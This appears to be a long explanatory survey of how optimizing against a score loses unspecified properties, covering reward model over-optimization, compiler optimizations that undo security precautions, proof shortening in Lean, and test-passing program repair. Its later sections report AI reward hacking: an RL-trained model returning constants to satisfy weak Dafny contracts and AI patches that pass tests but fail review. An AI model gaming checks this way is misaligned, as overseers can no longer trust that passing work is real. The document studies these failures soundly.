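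The construction moves a tiny amount of probability very far out. For example, suppose every program takes at least one second, and the probability that it takes longer than t seconds is 1/t². The average is 2 seconds. Now suppose training raises the share of programs that run for more than a million seconds, or about 12 days, from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The average rises to 22 seconds, because those programs take two million seconds on average. The KL divergence from the original distribution is only about 0.00015 nats, so a KL penalty would do almost nothing to prevent the change.

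Best-of-n can't produce this change because it multiplies any probability by at most n. Mroueh also gives a bound that uses chi-squared divergence. If the property has finite variance, this bound limits the shift under best-of-n to (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations, whatever the tails look like. The limit is 2.7 standard deviations for n = 16, 7.0 for n = 100 and 22 for n = 1,000, so without light tails the guarantee is weak for large n.

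Suppose an output's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, and someone keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the accepted outputs returns to that of a random draw as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score is then almost always due to a very large error, which is unrelated to quality. If the error has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

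*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) finds a third possibility between these two when quality is bounded. With normal errors, best-of-n approaches the highest possible quality. With errors whose tails shrink exponentially, quality levels off below the maximum, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually falls back to average. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, the heaviest-tailed errors produced a decline at all six correlations tested between score and quality. A higher correlation delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. One much milder heavy-tailed error produced no decline, although the theory implies one with enough candidates.

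It is unclear how often real scores have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from where it started, and its score would rise by only a few hundredths of a point. But a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them.

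### Correlations that fail at the top

Even when scores have light tails, a property that correlates positively with the score can become less common under strong selection. Suppose 90% of routines are careful, with speed scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. The other 10% are careless, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, because shortcuts sometimes make a routine very fast and sometimes very slow. The correlation between care and speed is about 0.2. Picking the faster of two routines lowers the chance of getting a careless one from 10% to 8%. But the fastest of 100 is careless about 71% of the time, because nearly all the extreme scores come from the careless group, whose scores vary more.

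Gui and colleagues prove that when a score's errors follow a normal distribution but are largest for the worst outputs, best-of-n with enough candidates does worse than picking at random. In one simulation where this setup caused a decline, the score still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

They also use a formula that covers all these cases and needs no assumption about normality. Let Q(u) be the average of the property among outputs that score higher than a fraction u of the reference distribution. The average after best-of-n is

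∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du,

which weights Q by the same density that gave the KL divergence. As n grows, the weight moves towards u = 1. At n = 64, almost half of it lies in the top 1% of scores, whereas a correlation averages over the whole range. Consequently, if the relation between score and property changes only in the top thousandth, the change has little effect until n approaches 1,000. A test with 100 candidates can't establish what happens with 10,000.

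Such reversals occur with real models, but not often. Gui and colleagues studied 65 combinations of task and reward model, using public data with 32 answers per question, all already checked automatically for correctness. The reward model provided the score, and correctness was the property it should have improved. In six combinations, answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average. All six involved writing Python programs. With one reward model, correctness peaked when the highest-scoring of 2 answers was chosen, and was 6 percentage points lower with the highest-scoring of 32. With three others, it declined from the start, by as much as 17 points.

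Ordinary measures could detect these failures. A reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted which combinations would benefit from a smaller n about as well as a measure of the top scores did. The more variable group in the mixture example therefore illustrates a possible failure and doesn't describe most reward models.

### Over-optimization curves

The best-known measurements of quality under increasing optimization come from OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models. To check whether the answers were improving, they used the large model's score, which they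 called the gold reward.

The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n followed the curve

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. For reinforcement learning, ln d replaces the second d. On the best-of-n curve, the gold reward peaks at some divergence and is back at its starting level at four times that divergence. The researchers chose the curve from data with up to 1,000 candidates, or 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with 60,000 candidates, or 10 nats.

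The early rise in proportion to √K agrees with the general bound. A jointly normal score and quality can't produce the later fall, because r · σ · m(n) never decreases when r is positive. Gao and colleagues also concluded that either the errors weren't normal or something beyond ordinary noise was involved. Kwa and colleagues think errors that depend on quality are the more likely cause, given the light tails they found in open reward models.

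Reinforcement learning produced much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some of the change was probably unrelated to the reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. The bound on a property's shift still holds, but it may be very loose. Without a penalty, the divergence in their training runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Under best-of-n, it grows only with the square root of ln n.

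*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's verdicts took the place of the gold reward. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length in the objective did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

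Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best achievable gain grows like √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Beyond K ≈ ln M, further optimization has no more information about quality to use. They tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 answers per question, again with a large model as the judge. The peak gain closely followed √(ln M), but a curve in ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. In the simplest version of their theory, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 37%.

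## What is lost when programs and proofs are made as short or as fast as possible?

Best-of-n chooses among the candidates a generator produces. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, instead rewrites one program many times. Each rewrite must preserve the program's specified behaviour, and most make it faster or shorter. An instruction that contributes nothing to that behaviour still takes time to run, so a good compiler deletes it, which resembles the exchange argument for a shared budget. But programmers sometimes include such an instruction for a reason the specification doesn't cover.

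### Erasing a password

*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) describes a function in the language C that reads a password, computes a hash (a kind of fingerprint) from it, overwrites the password with zeros and returns the hash. The overwriting keeps the password from staying in memory, where an attacker might reach it through a flaw elsewhere in the program.

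The password sits in a local variable, which in C stops existing when its function returns. No statement reads the variable after the function overwrites it with zeros, so the zeros can't affect the hash or anything else that C defines. The compiler may therefore delete the instructions that write them. GCC, a widely used C compiler, performs this optimization, called dead store elimination, by default whenever optimization is on. The function still returns the right hash for every password, so any test suite that compares hashes still passes, but the password stays in memory until other data happen to replace it.

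D'Silva and colleagues call this mismatch the correctness-security gap and find it in several other standard optimizations. Inlining copies the body of a function into the function that calls it. This avoids the overhead of a call, but the memory holding the password then lasts as long as the calling function. Code motion changes the order of steps. Suppose a program loads a secret only after checking the user's privileges. If most users have the required privileges, it is faster to load the secret first and clear it for those who don't. The final values are the same, but the secret is now briefly in memory during unprivileged runs too.

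D'Silva and colleagues describe two other classes of loss besides secrets that persist in memory. In one, the compiler deletes a security test because the language leaves some behaviour undefined. In the other, it opens a side channel, which leaks information indirectly, for example through running time. A programmer might give both branches of a condition the same number of multiplications and additions so that an attacker who measures the running time can't tell which branch ran. But if one branch computes the same expression three times, the compiler can compute it once and multiply by three, which gives the same result but means the branches no longer take the same time.

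### Why a correctness proof doesn't help

Researchers have formally proved dead store elimination correct, so the leftover password isn't the result of a bug. D'Silva and colleagues explain this with a definition of correctness that includes an observer. Two programs are equivalent for an observer if they can produce the same sequences of observations. For example, suppose one program sets x to 5 and y to x + 1, and another sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. An observer who sees only the final value of y sees 6 both times, but one who also sees x can tell the programs apart.

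Proofs about compilers usually don't state what the observer can see. In practice, the observer sees the state of an abstract machine based on the language standard: the values of variables, the stack of active function calls and the rest of the program's allocated memory. This state excludes running time and power use, and a local variable is no longer part of it once its function returns. On a real processor, the variable's old bytes stay where they were. If those bytes hold a password, that fact can't be expressed in a theorem about the abstract machine. A formally verified compiler guarantees that every write it deletes is irrelevant to the specified behaviour, so it can delete a write that clears the password just before the function returns.

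Extending the proof to cover what an attacker sees is possible but can be much harder. For dead store elimination, Deng and Namjoshi (2016) show that deciding whether the deletions were correct takes polynomial time, while deciding whether they introduced a new leak is undecidable in general. Even for programs with finitely many states, the second problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They therefore propose an efficient approximate method that never introduces a leak but may keep some writes unnecessarily. They also prove that for several other transformations, security does follow from correctness, so whether a correct optimization is also secure depends on the optimization as well as on the observer.

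### Undefined behaviour

The C standard leaves the outcome of some operations undefined, partly to give compilers room to optimize. These operations include dividing by zero, reading a variable before giving it a value, and adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. If a run of the program performs such an operation, the standard allows any result. A compiled program is therefore valid if it behaves correctly on all other runs, and the compiler is free to pick the fastest valid one.

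A programmer might try to catch sums that are too large with a test that stops the program if x + 100 < x. The test seems to work, since adding 100 to 2,147,483,600 in a typical 32-bit integer wraps around to −2,147,483,596. But x + 100 is less than x only if the sum overflows, and the standard permits any behavior in that case. The compiler can therefore treat the condition as always false and delete the test, much like the optional guards in the earlier toy example.

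A vulnerability in a Linux network driver (CVE-2009-1897) arose in a similar way. A pointer holds a memory address, and a null pointer refers to nothing. The driver mistakenly read a field through a pointer before testing whether the pointer was null. Because reading through a null pointer is undefined, the compiler could assume after the read that the pointer was not null, so it removed the test. A read through a null pointer normally crashes, but an attacker who could place data at address zero could make it succeed, and the test that would then have caught the null pointer was gone.

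GCC and Clang, another C compiler, warn about only some of these cases. D'Silva and colleagues say that STACK, a research tool by Wang and colleagues (2013), detects a wider range. Compiler developers and users also disagree about who is at fault. Xu, Lu and colleagues explain in *Silent Bugs Matter* that developers expect users to follow the language specification strictly and understand every assumption behind it, while users may wrongly assume their code is secure.

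### Constant-time cryptography

Cryptographic code offers the best measurements of how often compilers undo a programmer's precautions. An attacker who can time a program may learn about its secret key if the key determines which instructions run or which memory addresses the program reads. Programmers therefore write constant-time code, which avoids both. To choose between x and y according to a secret bit, for instance, they turn the bit into a mask, a number whose binary digits are all 1 or all 0, and compute

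(x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask).

With x = 1100, y = 1010 and the mask 1111, this gives 1100 OR 0000, which is x. With the mask 0000 it gives 0000 OR 1010, which is y. The processor performs the same steps either way.

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, tested whether such precautions survive compilation. They compiled the March 2023 versions of eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM (the compiler framework behind Clang), at seven optimization levels and for six processor architectures. They then ran each program with different secret keys and compared the instructions it executed and the memory addresses it used. After filtering out problems already present in the source code, they found branches that depended on the secret in 7.5% of the 5,716 compiled programs and memory accesses that depended on it in 6.4%. The two groups may overlap,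 so between 7.5% and 14% of the programs had at least one of these faults.

LLVM usually removes the mask in two steps. A stage that simplifies arithmetic replaces the mask calculation with a single, equivalent "select" operation. A later stage chooses instructions for the particular processor, and on RISC-V and MIPS it uses a conditional branch, which is what the programmer was trying to avoid. Neither step changes the output. The affected libraries included HACL*, whose source code had been formally proved free of side channels.

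These percentages count every combination of compiler, settings and processor equally, so they don't measure how many programs in actual use are insecure. The common x86-64 and 64-bit ARM processors had fewer problems than the rarer ones, and a secret-dependent branch may leak only one bit, or nothing that an attacker could use. But the method could also miss problems that appear only with unusual keys. The study shows most clearly that the precautions are fragile. One masking pattern, used in several libraries, remained effective with every compiler tested. When the researchers made harmless edits to such patterns, for example by moving the mask calculation into its own function, secret-dependent operations reappeared.

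More aggressive optimization seems to make matters worse. Schneider and colleagues found more problems with newer compilers and fewer with optimization off, although their machines ran out of memory analysing some of the unoptimized programs. But turning optimization off isn't a reliable fix. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) describes exploitable leaks caused by lower optimization in Kyber and HQC, two encryption algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The compiler had translated division by a constant into instructions whose running time depends on the number being divided. C doesn't specify timing, so a correct compiler may change it at any optimization setting.

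Compiler developers are now adding ways to state that code must run in constant time. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a selection operation that LLVM must not turn into a branch. The operation was still under review in December 2025. *FreeSBee* (2026) adds a constant-time stage to CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. CompCert's original proof didn't cover timing, so constant-time execution needed separate work.

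### Superoptimizers

An ordinary compiler applies rewrites that its engineers chose, so its output usually retains some of the structure of the source code. A superoptimizer searches among instruction sequences for the shortest or fastest one that does the same job, so it can return programs that no engineer had in mind. Henry Massalin introduced the term in 1987 for a program that tried sequences in order of length. His best-known example computes the sign of a number x, giving 1 if x is positive, 0 if it is zero and −1 if it is negative. A programmer would normally write a comparison for each case. Massalin's version has four instructions and no comparisons. It uses a second variable y, whose starting value doesn't matter, and the carry bit, which the processor sets when an addition or subtraction runs past the available digits.

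1. Add x to itself. The carry becomes 1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise, because negative numbers begin with the binary digit 1.
2. Subtract both y and the carry from y. This leaves −1 in y if x was negative and 0 otherwise, and the carry stays the same.
3. Subtract both x and the carry from 0. The carry becomes 0 if both were 0, and 1 otherwise.
4. Add both y and the carry to y, which now holds the answer.

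For a positive x the last step gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, for zero it gives 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, and for a negative x it gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The program is correct and very short, but none of its lines corresponds to "x is negative". If someone later wants to treat every number between −10 and 10 as zero, there is no line to edit, and they will probably have to rewrite the program from scratch.

Trying every sequence quickly becomes impossible as programs get longer, so STOKE, the system that Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken presented in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), searches at random. It starts from a compiled program, generates test inputs and proposes small changes to the instructions. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives the cost that STOKE minimizes as

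a × (mismatch with the original's outputs) + b × (estimated running time),

where a and b are weights. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost and sometimes accepts one that raises it, so the search can pass through incorrect programs on the way to a better correct one. At the end it takes all rewrites whose cost is within 20% of the lowest, measures their actual running times and returns the best. Readability doesn't appear in the cost, so STOKE keeps a readable structure only if that structure happens to be fast.

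Superoptimizers can compare programs by tests or by an equivalence proof, and each method leaves different properties unchecked. Suppose a routine returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer. The most negative integer, −2,147,483,648, has no positive counterpart that fits in 32 bits, so the specification requires the routine to return the largest available integer for that input, which takes extra instructions. A thousand random inputs have only about a 1 in 4.3 million chance of including it, so a search that relies on those tests will almost certainly drop the special case to save time.

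An equivalence proof covers all 4.3 billion inputs, which would rule out the shortened routine, but it compares only the results that someone has listed as outputs. Massalin's program, for example, overwrites x. It would pass an equivalence check that compares only the answer in y, even if the surrounding code still needed x. The proof also doesn't limit running time or what remains in memory, so a superoptimizer with a perfect equivalence checker can still delete the instructions that erase a password.

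### Shorter proofs

The same issue arises with mathematical proofs written in Lean, although the check is much stronger. A Lean proof is typically a list of tactics, which are commands that transform what remains to be proved, and Lean accepts the proof only if it establishes the theorem. *ImProver 2* (2026) treats any two accepted proofs of the same theorem as equivalent, but they can differ greatly in length, structure and checking time.

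*ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o, with feedback from Lean, to rewrite existing proofs to improve a chosen score. When the goal was to use fewer tactics, it shortened about 35% of the proofs, by 55% on average. It shortened only 12% of the proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the difficulty of the material, though Mathlib's reviewers may also have already removed much of the excess.

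Ahuja and colleagues also wanted proofs with a clearer structure, which they measured by the share of tactics that state an intermediate claim. People often find this style more readable, but as Ahuja and colleagues point out, a proof can score well by stating many claims that it never uses. They also combined brevity and structure in a score that deducts 1 point for every tactic and awards 5 for each one that states a claim. A useless claim with a one-step proof adds two tactics and so earns 5 − 2 = 3 points, and a prover could keep adding such claims to raise its score. To avoid this, they gave the model human-written examples to imitate instead of having it maximize the score alone.

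In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) started with much longer proofs, written by models whose training rewarded only correctness. One such proof, for a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, is 4,357 lines long. The researchers trained a model to shorten proofs and applied it repeatedly, each time keeping the shortest version that Lean accepted. On miniF2F, a set of mostly school-competition problems, the average length fell from 334 to 75 tokens (words and symbols). On PutnamBench, which contains university competition problems, it fell from 1,468 to 811.

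After shortening, 114 of the 194 proofs from miniF2F were more than 10% faster to check, mainly because the originals contained superfluous steps. But some became much slower. One theorem concerns two whole numbers, m and n. Its original proof uses a quick test to rule out all but two of the values of m from 1 to 71, then tries 71 values of n with each of those two, for a total of 142 combinations. ProofOptimizer removed the test, which isn't logically necessary, so the shorter proof works through all 71 × 71 = 5,041 combinations and takes 74.6 seconds to check instead of 4.9.

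Gu and colleagues then minimized heartbeats, Lean's count of its own computational work. No miniF2F proof became slower, and the proofs still became much shorter, because shorter proofs usually take less computation to check.

| Quantity minimized | Average length, miniF2F | Average length, PutnamBench | miniF2F proofs over 10% faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original proofs) | 334 | 1,468 | – |
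| Length | 75 | 811 | 114 of 194 |
| Heartbeats | 96 | 904 | 138 of 194 |

The effect on readability is less clear, because Gu and colleagues measured length and speed but not how well people understood the proofs. One of their examples suggests that shortening can remove the explanation, though a single tactic is surely easier to take in than a page of needless steps. In this example, each term of a sequence is 1 more than the one before, the first 98 terms add up to 137, and the task is to find the sum of the 2nd, 4th, 6th and so on up to the 98th. Each of those 49 terms is 1 more than its predecessor, so if they add up to E, the others add up to E − 49. Then 2E − 49 = 137, and E = 93. The original Lean proof takes a longer route but derives a general formula for the terms. The short proof uses one tactic to write out both sums term by term and another to solve the resulting linear equations.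 It takes Lean 10.8 seconds instead of 0.9, and it doesn't show the reader why the answer is 93.

Comments can disappear as well, even though this measure of length ignores them. In another example, the original proof includes comments that explain a search through 448 possible values. ProofOptimizer replaced the whole search, including the comments, with one automatic tactic.

### If it mattered, why did nobody specify it?

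One objection is that a property missing from the specification can't have been important, since anyone who needed it would have asked for it. Proofs are a good test of this objection because checking them leaves so little doubt about correctness. The answer of 93 is just as certain even though its proof is slow and uninformative. If people only ever cite the theorem, the objection is right, because the strange proof does no harm.

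How a proof is written matters once someone has to work with the proof itself. According to Ahuja and colleagues, expert authors always revise a finished proof to make it more readable and robust, and Mathlib's maintainers require such revisions before they accept a contribution. Lean doesn't require them, but the maintainers do because hundreds of people will have to read and extend the library. Checking time also matters more in a library, where a change to one file can force Lean to recheck many others. Shortened proofs can also be better training data. A model that Gu and colleagues trained on them solved about 2% more of miniF2F than one trained on the originals.

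People also tend not to specify properties they have always received without asking. A mathematician who proves a theorem by hand usually needs some idea of why it is true, and part of that idea shows in the proof. So there was little reason to require an explanation until machines began to produce proofs without one.

The password case is different because the programmer did ask for the property. The source code explicitly says to overwrite the password, but ordinary C gives that instruction no meaning if nothing reads the result afterward. Microsoft had to provide a special function, SecureZeroMemory, to do the overwriting. The password stays in memory even if the programmer is responsible for not knowing this, as many compiler developers reasonably believe.

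Some needs also arise only after the specification is complete. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) notes that two proofs of the same theorem can differ in which versions of Lean accept them. Its benchmark of 60 proofs therefore lists the Lean versions that each rewritten proof must work with. An author who writes for a single version has no reason to require compatibility with others, and may not discover the problem until an upgrade breaks the proof.

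## What happens to AI-written code when only the tests or the specification count?

Software tools were writing code to satisfy tests before language models could. A generate-and-validate repair system starts with a program that fails some of its tests, produces modified versions, and accepts any version that passes every test. One such system, GenProg, once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. GenProg deletes and replaces statements at random, and inserts statements copied from elsewhere in the same program. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 faults in real C programs.

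### Repair by deletion

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They ran the patched programs on the test inputs, compared the outputs with the correct ones, and worked out what each successful patch did.

| System | Patches examined | Correct output on every test | Of those, equivalent to one deletion | Correct patches |
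| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

Most of the patches passed because the test scripts were faulty. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only whether the program reported a normal exit, not what it output. The test script for PHP was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the copy of PHP that it had just modified. A patch could therefore make the test script stop early and report success. Better scripts would have rejected these patches.

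The deletions are harder to dismiss because those patches passed the tests. Of the 181 that passed, 163 had the same effect as removing one statement or block, or inserting one return or exit. In a typical case, one test triggers a fault in a feature that no other test uses, so a patch that disables the feature passes. For example, libtiff contained a badly written guard against integer overflow. The guard wrongly stopped the program in one test, and no test checked that it caught real overflows. The patches removed the guard, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code.

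GenProg's score counts passed tests and doesn't favour deletion. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a candidate either passes that test or gains nothing. Without partial progress to guide it, the search is close to random, and the outcome depends on which kinds of change are common among those that pass. There are usually many more ways to disable a misbehaving feature than to repair it. People who fix the same fault know what the feature is for, so they rarely consider removing it.

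Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to see how much the elaborate searches contributed. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 faults, compared with 18 for GenProg and 27 for AE. It found correct patches for 3 faults, compared with 2 for GenProg and 3 for AE. A few deletions are correct. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) shows a PHP fault where the developers' own fix also removed an if statement. GenProg's 110 passing patches cover only 18 faults, so the number of patches somewhat overstates the evidence.

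Stronger tests eliminated the deletions but didn't produce repairs. Qi and colleagues fixed the scripts, added tests that exposed each incorrect patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two of the faults, all of them wrong. When they added tests for those too, it found none. One explanation is that GenProg could hardly ever generate a correct patch. A later system had correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults within its range of possible changes, and GenProg had them for only 3 of those 20. However, *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) reports that test suites with higher coverage did lead to better patches in a study of GenProg and RSRepair on 998 bugs. Both results are possible because tests can only filter the candidates that a generator produces.

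An earlier experiment found that developers could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is less surprising given that most of the patches delete functionality. A program with a missing feature has less code to understand, so measuring maintainability alone would have made the patches look like an improvement.

### Training against a verifier

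Unlike repair tools such as GenProg, a language model trained with reinforcement learning carries what it learns from one task to the next, so if it finds a way of passing by accident, it can learn to use it repeatedly. In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) followed a model's programs as this happened.

The model had 7 billion parameters, and its tasks were programming problems translated into Dafny, with 618 for training and 265 for validation. Each task came with a description in English and a contract, a formal specification with preconditions on the inputs and postconditions on the result. The model had to write the body of the program, and Dafny's verifier tried to prove that the body met the contract for every permitted input. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify,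 and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the contract or switched off verification also earned 0. Tan gave the partial reward because a model new to the task almost never writes programs that verify, so most attempts would otherwise have earned the same score.

Average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. A program earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled, so between 53% and 58% of programs verified at the peak, depending on how many of the others compiled. Before training, possibly none verified, since an average of 0.022 could come from 22% of programs compiling without verifying.

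Tan then read the outputs logged throughout training for the five validation tasks. The model's additions to the program quickly became very short and settled into repeated templates. One task, about packing cowbells, asked for a particular number, but its postcondition required only that the result be at least 0. The model wrote one line that returned 0. The verifier correctly accepted it because the contract was weak, like the weak specifications that George and colleagues found among those written by models.

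In another task, the contract defined a helper function that computed the area of a farm, ab − a − b + 1, and required the program to return the same number. The model called the helper. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, but the program gives the right answer, and a programmer who reused an existing function would normally get credit for it. It harms the training, not a user who only wants the area, because the model gets full reward without learning to work anything out.

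The training method explains how such shortcuts spread. For each task, the model wrote eight programs. The method subtracted the group's average reward from each program's reward, then divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two programs return 0 and verify, while the other six are real attempts at the problem that compile but don't verify. The average reward is 0.325. The two shortcuts score about +1.7 and the six attempts about −0.6, so the update makes the shortcut more likely and the real attempts less likely, even if one of them was one line away from a proof.

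Weakly specified tasks also supply more than their share of the training signal. If all eight programs get the same reward, every comparison is zero and the model learns nothing. With a reward of 1 or 0, and a probability p that a program verifies, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 8% when p is 1% and 83% when p is 20%. The model will therefore usually learn nothing at first from a hard task with a sound contract, but it will usually learn something from a task it can sometimes pass by returning a constant. The partial reward for compiling changes these numbers and adds another shortcut, since a program that compiles gets 0.1 even if it is far from being proved.

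Tan used no KL penalty and did not reward brevity. One line is often enough to satisfy a weak contract, so the code became shorter as a side effect of optimizing it to pass, as in the earlier example of sorting routines that passed more often when they were short.

The diagnosis is based on five tasks, so it shows that these shortcuts occurred but not how much of the reward came from them. Some of the shortening may also be harmless, since an untrained model can write a lot of text that doesn't compile. The growing similarity between successive outputs is weaker evidence than their length, because Tan measured similarity to each task's final program, and almost any training run that converges will get closer to its endpoint. Even so, the experiment has an advantage over most evidence about AI-written code because it records the same model's outputs on the same tasks as optimization pressure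 increases.

### Training on better contracts

Tan responded by removing the tasks with poor contracts. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 rated every Dafny task in Vericoding, the benchmark that had supplied the first run's tasks. It scored each task's difficulty, how faithfully the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution the contract gave away. Discarding the tasks with bad ratings left 1,149 of 2,334. The filter kept 29% of the tasks from the same source as the first run's, and 58% of the others. These percentages don't measure how common weak contracts are, because the ratings came from a model and the filter also removed tasks that were too easy.

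On the filtered tasks, a new run's reward on unseen problems rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Reward on training tasks also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so the model wasn't just memorizing the training set. In Tan's interpretation, removing the easy ways to earn reward made the signal more faithful but sparser, leaving the model with too few tasks that it solved only some of the time. The difference between 0.58 and 0.25 doesn't measure the share of the first run's reward that came from shortcuts, because the second run used other kinds of task and a different output format.

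A third run used a model with 30 billion parameters and gave it up to four attempts at each task, with the verifier's error messages in between. The share of unseen tasks that it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. (The thesis's abstract describes a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% is the smaller model's final average reward with one attempt.)

Even with the filtered contracts, the outputs became shorter again, falling from an average of about 220 tokens to fewer than 130. The reward included a length penalty, but it began only at 5,120 tokens. The drop may be partly because the model often cut a program down after it failed. Of 558 logged training attempts that began with a failed program, 293 later shrank to an empty or nearly empty one. Filtering the contracts removed some of the reasons to write too little, but the reward still gave 0.1 to an empty body that compiles,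 which is more than an ambitious program earns if it contains a type error.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

Most AI-written code has no formal contract. An agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) tries to fix a reported problem in an existing project, and a test suite checks the result. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of this kind, contains 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. In an actual project, a change that passes the tests is still only a proposal, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers read and then either merge or send back.

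METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the gap between the two standards. It paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and all those in the main analysis had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had once merged them all.

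That last figure shows how inconsistent reviewing is, and METR used it to adjust the results. If a model passes the tests on 60% of the problems and the maintainers would merge its patch for 25%, the raw gap is 35 percentage points. Dividing 25% by 0.68 gives about 37%, which reduces the gap to 23 points. The real gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

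The adjustment assumes that reviewers are as likely to reject a good AI patch by mistake as a good human one. It's hard to know whether this is true, because a maintainer might recognize a human patch that is already part of the project. The gap also varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so that reviewer's strictness might explain some of the difference.

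Some patches were rejected because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't check. Others were rejected because they broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem, so for those the tests were too weak. The 24-point gap combines these two kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

Code quality did not simply decline as models got better at passing tests. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on code quality where the earlier model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 did clearly worse on quality than Anthropic's models. METR also estimated that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it treats this as weak evidence because most of the difference disappears when the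 analysis includes only models that led the field at release.

These results don't show whether training on tests caused the gap, because all five models had finished training and METR didn't compare them with earlier versions. A model that had only imitated human code might also write patches that work but don't suit a particular project. METR also stresses that it hasn't found a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers agreed to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

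Agents in actual use can revise their code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that projects merged 84% of the pull requests from Claude, 74% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 43% of those from Devin, another coding agent, after adjusting for other differences. These figures are consistent with METR's because they come from projects that chose to use agents, often for tasks that somebody thought suitable, and people may have corrected the code before merging it.

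### Newer models

The models in METR's study are now old, and their successors pass nearly all of the benchmark's tests. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%, and Vals AI stopped running the benchmark on new models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark as flawed. At 97%, the tests can do little to distinguish one model from another. METR's 24-point gap can't simply be subtracted from that score, because the gap might have grown or shrunk since the study.

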